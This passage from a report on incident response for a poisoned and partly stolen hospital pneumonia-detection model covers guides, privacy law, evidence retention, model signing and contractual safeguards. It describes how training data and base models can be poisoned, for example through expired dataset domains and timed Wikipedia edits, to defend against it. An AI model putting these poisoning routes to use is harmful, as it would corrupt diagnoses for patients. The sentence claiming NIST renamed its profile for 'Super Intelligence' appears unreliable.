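By 10 May, the vendor has retrained the detector from a clean copy of the base model, using only records it has verified. It tests the new version on each age group and adds the grey square to known pneumonia scans to see whether the scores fall. It then runs the new version alongside the February version for two weeks without showing clinicians the new scores. Radiologists review the cases where the two versions disagree before the hospitals approve the release.

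OWASP advises customers to get a written closure statement from the vendor, covering what it fixed and what risk remains. The hospitals should ask for separate answers about theft and tampering. The vendor can show that every record in the pool now matches a trusted original, but it can't retrieve the copied scans or prove that the intruder didn't take the weights. The hospitals could therefore close the investigation into tampering while they continue to monitor leak sites for the stolen scans and answer patients' questions.

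### What the guides supply and omit

No single guide covers this incident from start to finish. Nelson and colleagues leave out step-by-step procedures, which the 2012 edition covered in more detail, because they say these now vary too much and change too often for one static document. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has the narrower purpose of helping companies and government share information about AI security incidents.

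| Guide | Most useful here | Main gap here |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Setting priorities, assigning authority, checking backups | No detailed procedures for repairing a model |
| CoSAI | Copying weights, returning to an earlier version, assigning responsibilities | Covers language models and AI agents, not image classifiers |
| OWASP | Comparing hashes, testing against a clean version, rechecking past results | Focuses on generative AI |
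| CISA | Sharing information with government and other companies | Leaves out risks to patients |

CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data leaves much of the response for a team to work out itself. A program scans the data for unusual labels or shifts in distribution, a person reviews the results, and the playbook ends. It doesn't cover freezing retraining, removing the poison or telling anyone, although other parts of the framework cover some of these steps.

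The guidance also gives legal notices less attention than their deadlines require. OWASP lists reporting duties among the factors to consider before declaring an incident, but its chapter on attacks on outside model providers leaves deciding on breach notices to "post-incident activity". A hospital that followed that order could easily miss the 72-hour deadline. CoSAI describes attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity or accessibility as breaches, even when the effect is indirect. This is too broad for the GDPR, under which adding 250 invented scans may not be a personal data breach.

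CISA's playbook is voluntary and doesn't override any legal duty. It doesn't cover risks to human life and health, according to the text reproduced by the Cloud Security Alliance. CISA tells organisations to handle those risks under their own procedures, so the hospitals would need a separate plan for withdrawing the detector and calling patients back.

Health-sector guidance may fill some of these gaps. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), a US industry group that works with government on cybersecurity, announced plans in *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) for playbooks on AI incidents and for guardrails on systems other than language models, including predictive ones. The pneumonia detector is a predictive system, so this work could be more relevant to the hospitals than CoSAI's or OWASP's. In April 2026, HSCC published a guide to the risks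 of outside AI suppliers. It later published a governance guide that covers data poisoning, according to Paone's *AHA promotes new AI cybersecurity guide from Health Sector Coordinating Council* (2026). DHI, a health technology publication, reports that the Coalition for Health AI, another industry group, was also preparing a playbook for hospital security chiefs, due by the end of 2026.

### Evidence that privacy rules say to delete

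At the start of an investigation, investigators can't know which records will matter, so they have good reason to copy everything. If the vendor had kept only the 12,000 altered labels it found on the first day, it might never have discovered the 250 invented scans. But the GDPR requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Keeping a sealed copy of a million scans also creates another collection that someone could steal.

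The guides don't resolve this conflict. Nelson and colleagues recommend following both the organisation's evidence procedures and its data retention policies, which may be incompatible. OWASP recommends putting evidence, including training data, in immutable storage, which prevents changes and usually prevents deletion for a set period. This protects the evidence from the intruder but makes it hard to honour a patient's erasure request. CoSAI suggests deciding how long to keep data when designing the system. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a hospital that built its system without making that decision.

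One solution is to keep everything at first, then delete data in stages. At hour 0, the vendor seals a full copy in a separate account that nobody can open without approval from two people, one of them at a hospital. It sets the storage lock to expire after a few weeks but can extend it. Once investigators have accounted for every record, they keep the logs, the altered labels with their original values, the invented scans, the relevant versions of the weights, and a hash of every file. They delete the rest unless a court, the police or a likely lawsuit requires them to keep it.

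A typical hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for all 1,033,000 scans need about 33 megabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for the scans themselves. The hashes can later prove whether a file has changed, but they can't restore the original, so the vendor must finish its comparisons before deleting anything. The list of hashes still needs protection, because someone who already has an exact copy of a patient's scan could use the list to check whether that scan was in the training data.

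If one of the 12,000 patients asks for erasure during the investigation, the hospital can take the scan out of the training pool while keeping the sealed copy. The GDPR exempts data needed for legal claims from erasure. That exemption doesn't justify keeping a million scans indefinitely in case someone sues, so the hospitals should set a date to review whether to keep them. The hospitals should make that decision themselves, because the vendor is only their processor and may want to keep evidence for its own defence.

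### One response team or two?

The best argument for a single team is that the theft and the tampering leave traces in the same logs. An engineer who finds 12,000 altered labels has also found evidence that the intruder reached patients' data. If the privacy office worked separately, it might tell the authority about the copied scans without mentioning the altered labels. One team might also delete scans that the other still needed.

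A single team is also quicker. On the first day, the same people have to decide whether to replace the keys, freeze retraining and withdraw the detector, and a second chain of approval could delay all three decisions. A small hospital with only a few security and privacy staff might not be able to staff two full teams.

The data protection officer's role can complicate the response. Under the GDPR, public bodies, and organisations that process health data on a large scale, must appoint an officer to advise them, monitor their compliance and deal with the supervisory authority. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to carry out these tasks, and the officer must report directly to the highest level of management. The officer may have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interest. In a 2023 case about the chip maker X-FAB Dresden, the Court of Justice of the European Union held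 that a conflict can arise when those duties include deciding why and how to process personal data.

A data protection officer who helped decide to keep a million scans as evidence would later have to judge whether that decision was lawful. An incident commander might also press the officer to describe the breach as low-risk so that the hospitals could avoid notifying patients. But the officer can't stay out of the response, because the GDPR requires organisations to involve the officer promptly in all data protection matters.

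The guides don't give the data protection officer a clear role. CoSAI's table has a column for legal and compliance staff, but they are only "informed" when someone declares an incident. OWASP's list includes a legal adviser and an ethics adviser, but no data protection officer. HSCC (2026) lists a 2024 guide called *Coordinated Privacy Security Partnerships*, so the health sector has at least treated cooperation between privacy and security teams as a separate subject.

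Two teams would protect the officer's independence and let specialists work in parallel. One team would trace the copied data and prepare notices, while the other checked the labels and tested the detector. They would also finish at different times, as in the hospital case, where the tampering investigation closed first. But they would need a reliable way to share what they find, particularly in the first 72 hours.

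For an incident of this size, it seems better to start with shared triage and then split into two teams. In triage, the first assessment, staff establish what happened and decide what is urgent. One incident commander would run it, and everyone would use the same log and timeline. The commander would then appoint one lead to investigate what the intruder read and another to investigate what the intruder changed, and bring them together every few hours during the first three days. Neither lead could mark a record as clean or delete evidence without the other's agreement.

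The data protection officer would attend these meetings, see all the evidence and give advice, but would not vote. If the commander rejected that advice, the reason would go in the log, and the officer could go directly to the hospital's board. The clinical safety lead could withdraw the detector without waiting for either team. The 20 hospitals may have several data protection officers between them, so the hospitals should also agree which officer speaks to the vendor.

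Nelson and colleagues make a similar recommendation for large organisations with several response teams. They say the teams should form a single coordinated entity, such as a federation, with consistent procedures and shared information. They were writing about teams that cover different parts of an organisation, not separate teams for theft and tampering, but the reasoning seems to apply here too.

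## Which safeguards and duties should be in place before an attack?

The hospitals' vendor could recover from the March attack because it had kept trusted hashes and an earlier version, but it had no read logs, so it struggled to work out what the intruder had copied. All three safeguards are inexpensive, but the vendor has to set them up before an attack.

### What each safeguard protects

The table shows whether each safeguard protects confidentiality, integrity or both. The last column applies it to the March attack on the hospital model.

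| Safeguard | Confidentiality | Integrity | Effect in the March attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write permissions | Yes | Yes | One stolen key couldn't both copy and overwrite the data |
| Records of where data came from | No | Yes | The 250 invented scans would match no hospital's records |
| Signed datasets and weights | No | Yes | The training job would reject labels changed after signing |
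| A holding period for new data | No | Yes | The invented scans would miss the 5 March training run |
| Privacy tests per patient | Yes | No | The hospitals would know whom the stolen weights exposed most |
| Planted test records | Yes | Yes | A decoy in each hospital's folder could show which folders the intruder opened |
| Limits on access to weights | Yes | Only if they also restrict writing | The storage key wouldn't open the weights |

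Differential privacy would also count as a safeguard for both confidentiality and integrity, and secure aggregation only for confidentiality. The two categories overlap because some poisoned records make a model leak other people's data, so a safeguard that keeps such records out of the training data also protects privacy.

Separating permissions probably gives the most protection for the effort. An upload system needs to add new scans but not to open or replace old ones. The training job needs to read the data and write a candidate version, and only the person who approves releases needs to write to the registry.

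The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording the data's origin in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change them. A clinician who corrects a label would add and sign a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the vendor should abort the run and audit the whole database. A ledger that nobody can edit conflicts with patients' right to erasure, so the vendor should keep the scans elsewhere and put only their hashes in the ledger.

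A holding period gives people time to notice false data before a model is trained on it. The same guidance describes how attackers could exploit Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages at known times. Someone who makes false edits just before a snapshot can get them into training data before volunteers correct them, and one analysis found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The hospitals could hold new scans for two weeks, though this would delay the detector's training on them by the same amount. The hold would have to cover label corrections too, or the intruder's 12,000 altered labels would still have reached the March version. Someone would also have to check the data during those two weeks for the hold to achieve much.

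Testing the privacy risk to each patient takes much more computing time. If a full training run on the hospital model takes 200 hours, an audit like Knolle and colleagues', with 200 models each trained on half of the patients, would take about 20,000 hours, or six weeks on 20 machines. The vendor couldn't repeat that every month, but it could run a full audit once a year and whenever it changes the network or the image size. Between audits, it could run a quicker test that uses one ready-made reference model.

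The vendor can plant decoy patient files and set an alert for when one is opened. Nobody has a good reason to open a decoy, so an alert would reveal an intruder, provided that the vendor excludes the decoys from training and routine backups. The vendor can also keep a few scans with known diagnoses outside the main account and score every new version of the model on them. A sudden change in those scores would be a reason to stop the release.

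### How signing works

An attacker who can replace a file can sometimes replace the checksum posted beside it as well. A digital signature prevents this by requiring a private key that the attacker doesn't have. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes a method that works for models of any size:

1. The vendor computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings.
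2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, which is one file in a fixed format.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key and stores the signature with the model.
4. Before loading the model, the live service checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the hospitals trust this signer.
5. It computes the hashes again from the files on its own disk. If any of them differs from the manifest, it refuses to load the model.

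The vendor should sign the model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before release. The live service should check the signature just before it loads the model, in case an insider has altered the weights since signing. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models, so some tools use certificates that expire soon after signing. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI.

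### Why a poisoned model can have a valid signature

If the vendor had signed the March version as soon as it was trained on 5 March, and the live service had checked the signature on 7 March, the check would have passed because nobody had changed the weights in between. The check would have caught an intruder who overwrote the weights on 6 March, but not the altered labels, which had already affected the weights during training.

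CoSAI accepts that a signature can reveal only changes made between signing and checking, and that it doesn't guarantee a model's performance. C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where media came from, is less careful. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends using a dataset's stored hash to verify that a poisoning attack hasn't modified it, but this detects only changes made after the hash was computed.

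If each hospital signed its scans and labels earlier, before uploading them, an intruder at the vendor couldn't relabel a scan without invalidating the signature, and the training job could reject any scan that no hospital had signed. An intruder in a hospital's upload system could still get false scans signed, and a dishonest clinician could still sign a false correction.

A signature can also cover statements about a model, such as which data and base model were used to build it or how it scored on a test. The signature identifies who made these statements but doesn't prove they are true. If the vendor later found a bad batch of scans, a signed list of the data used for each release would show which versions to withdraw.

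### What the law requires in advance

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires here | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 25 | The hospitals | Data protection built into the design, with no more personal data than needed | In force |
| GDPR Article 32 | The hospitals and the vendor | Security that suits the risk, with regular testing | In force |
| GDPR Article 35 | The hospitals | An impact assessment before high-risk processing starts | In force |
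| AI Act Article 10 | The detector's provider | Records of where training data came from; checks for errors and bias | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 15(5) | The detector's provider | Measures against poisoning and confidentiality attacks, where appropriate | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US hospitals and their vendors | Risk analysis, access controls, policies to protect integrity | In force |
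| Proposed HIPAA revision | The same | Technical controls for integrity, an inventory that includes AI, yearly vendor checks | Not final |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Manufacturers of connected medical devices | A plan for handling vulnerabilities, security updates, a list of software components | In force |
| FDA change control plans | Manufacturers that want updates approved in advance | A description of planned updates and how to test them | Available, optional |

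Article 15(5) of the AI Act is the most specific of these rules. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and confidentiality attacks, so a provider can't comply by dealing only with theft. But the EU has postponed it, so it won't bind the hospital model's provider for another 20 months. Until then, the hospitals have to rely on the more general Article 32 of the GDPR, which covers integrity but doesn't mention models.

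HIPAA's current integrity standard requires policies and procedures, but not technical controls. The revision HHS proposed in the Federal Register (2025) would require organisations to have controls that protect health information from improper alteration, and to test them at least once a year. Organisations would also have to list AI software in their inventories if they used patients' data to train it.

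The same proposal would drop an existing provision on mechanisms to confirm that nobody has altered records without authorization, because HHS considers such checks a common feature of hardware and protocols. This seems a mistake for training data, because a storage system's built-in check catches a damaged file, but if an intruder uses a valid key to change a label, the system accepts the new label as correct.

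The revision may never take this form. It would be the first change to the Security Rule since 2013, and the government now lists it as a "long-term action" (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). In November 2026, the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-record software, was still urging HHS to issue a new proposal (EHR Association, 2026, *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”*). The final HIPAA rule that HHS published on 19 November changes the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*).

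The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the detector as a medical device. Retraining it every month could require repeated applications, so the manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended updates, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. Updates that follow the plan need no new application, so a poisoned update can go out without further review if it passes the agreed tests. The March version might well have passed a test of overall results, so the plan should require separate results for each age group.

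### Choosing a standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is probably the most useful standard for the hospitals. It divides duties among developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who deploy it; and data custodians, who control data permissions and data integrity. One organisation can have several roles. The vendor would be a developer and a system operator, and the hospitals would be data custodians and probably system operators too.

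ETSI's requirements also cover models that keep changing. Organisations must repeat their data checks when they revise a model based on user feedback, and should treat a major update as a new model that needs new security tests. Developers must publish hashes of the components they share. The standard is voluntary, but its mandatory wording makes it easy to copy into a contract.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance gives more practical detail on protecting data, and its ten practices include encryption, access controls and signed revisions. It is less helpful on how a hospital and its vendor should divide responsibility.

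CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is strongest on engineering. For example, it warns that an insider could alter a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and then force a restart, so that training continues from the altered copy. It recommends signing checkpoints and having two people review changes to the model's code. Its list of threats to training includes tampering with weights but not stealing them. Consumer privacy is outside the paper's scope, so the hospitals would need another source for the privacy half of their plan.

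NIST's Cyber AI Profile isn't ready to use as a standard. The preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) was open for comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST has since replaced "AI" in the name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The profile will cover the security of AI systems and the use of AI in attacks and in defence.

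### One risk assessment for privacy and security

The hospitals need a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 and a security risk assessment under Article 32. Both start from what the pipeline stores, who can read it and who can change it. The hospitals could establish these facts once and use them in both assessments.

| Shared finding | Security question | Privacy question |
|---|---|---|
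| One key can read and overwrite everything | How quickly could the vendor restore clean data? | Whose scans could a thief copy, and how might that harm them? |
| Twenty upload systems can add scans | Would anyone notice 250 false ones? | Could false copies help reveal who was a patient? |
| An outside developer supplied the base model | Could it contain a backdoor? | Could it store scans during fine-tuning? |
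| The vendor keeps 24 earlier versions | Is at least one of them clean? | What could a thief learn by comparing them? |

ETSI supports combining the two, since its threat modelling covers data poisoning and membership inference together. The last row of the table shows the main benefit. The vendor may need a very old version to recover from a slow attack, but each old version it keeps gives a thief more to compare. Working alone, a security team might keep all the old versions online and a privacy team might delete them. Together they could keep the older versions offline, encrypted and with an expiry date.

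The assessments still differ in three ways. First, Article 35 requires the hospitals to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, including whether 300,000 scans would do instead of a million. Security assessors usually take the million as given. Second, ETSI lets system operators choose controls according to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance", whereas the GDPR requires an assessment of the risk to people, who haven't agreed to the hospitals' tolerance. Third, if a high risk to people remains after all the planned safeguards, the hospitals must consult the data protection authority before they start, rather than have a manager accept the risk.

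For this reason the hospitals should score each threat separately for damage to the service and harm to patients, and never average the two scores. Stolen weights might score 1 out of 5 for damage to the service and 5 for harm to patients. The average of 3 would make a serious privacy risk look moderate.

### Who answers for a fault in the base model?

Faults can enter a base model without the developer's knowledge. Some public image datasets are only lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures it hosts. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker could spend as little as $60 to gain enough control of one such dataset to poison it. The dataset's curators can prevent this by publishing a hash of each picture, so that users can discard any that have changed.

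If the developer didn't check those hashes and the base model contains a backdoor, who is responsible depends on the harm. A patient whose scan leaked could claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. Any hospital or vendor responsible for the violation can be liable for the whole amount, and can then recover a share from the others. A patient's GDPR claim against the base model's developer would be unlikely to succeed, because that developer ordinarily never handles patient data.

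A patient whose pneumonia the detector missed would seek compensation under product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective detector can be liable even if an intruder's actions contributed to the injury. The manufacturer of a component, such as the base model, can be liable too, but the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The detector's manufacturer would therefore have to pay the full compensation if a volunteer project had published the base model.

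Signing a model can't make its producer "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", although CoSAI claims it does. A signature may show that someone else altered the model after its release, but if the fault was already there, the signature is evidence of who released it.

The hospitals can't negotiate with a developer they have only downloaded a file from. ETSI itself notes that some of its duties for developers are less applicable to open-source models. It puts more of the work on the user instead, who must rerun evaluations on the model and justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented one. The hospitals can make the vendor do this, and their contract could also require:

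- separate permissions for each task, with a log of reads as well as changes
- signed releases that identify the training data and the base model
- notice within 24 hours of suspected tampering, even if nobody has copied any data
- a set of trusted hashes that the hospitals keep themselves
- proof that the vendor has deleted any data it promised not to keep

Under the GDPR, a vendor that hires a subcontractor to process patients' data remains fully liable to the hospitals for the subcontractor's work. The parties can agree by contract who ultimately pays a claim, but they can't take away a patient's right to bring one.

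### What small hospitals can afford

HHS estimated that its proposed HIPAA revision would cost about $9.3 billion in the first year, according to the National Law Review. It also certified in the Federal Register that the revision would not have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small organisations. Both could be true if the cost were spread across enough organisations, but a hospital with one IT employee might find it harder to spare the staff time than the money.

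Several of the most useful safeguards require few resources. A hospital that contributes 50,000 scans can keep a hash of each in a 1.6-megabyte file. Two years of monthly detector versions, at 40 megabytes each, take up less than one gigabyte. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* demonstrates free software that can sign a model with one command and check it with another. Turning on read logs and replacing a shared key with separate logins takes some work by the vendor, but no research.

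Small hospitals should share the expensive work. The 20 hospitals could jointly pay for one patient-level audit and one independent security test of the vendor, and all use the results. The proposed HIPAA revision would require something similar, with yearly written verification based on an analysis by someone with cybersecurity expertise. The hospitals can put the same requirement in their contract now, without waiting for the rule.

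The US government's voluntary "405(d)" programme publishes free guidance on cybersecurity practices for health organisations of all sizes, but the EHR Association notes that its core publications date from 2023. Most of the experiments on poisoning and leakage in medical models came later. A small hospital that can't get basic terms from a vendor would probably be safer with a detector that doesn't retrain on its patients' scans, even if it is slightly less accurate.
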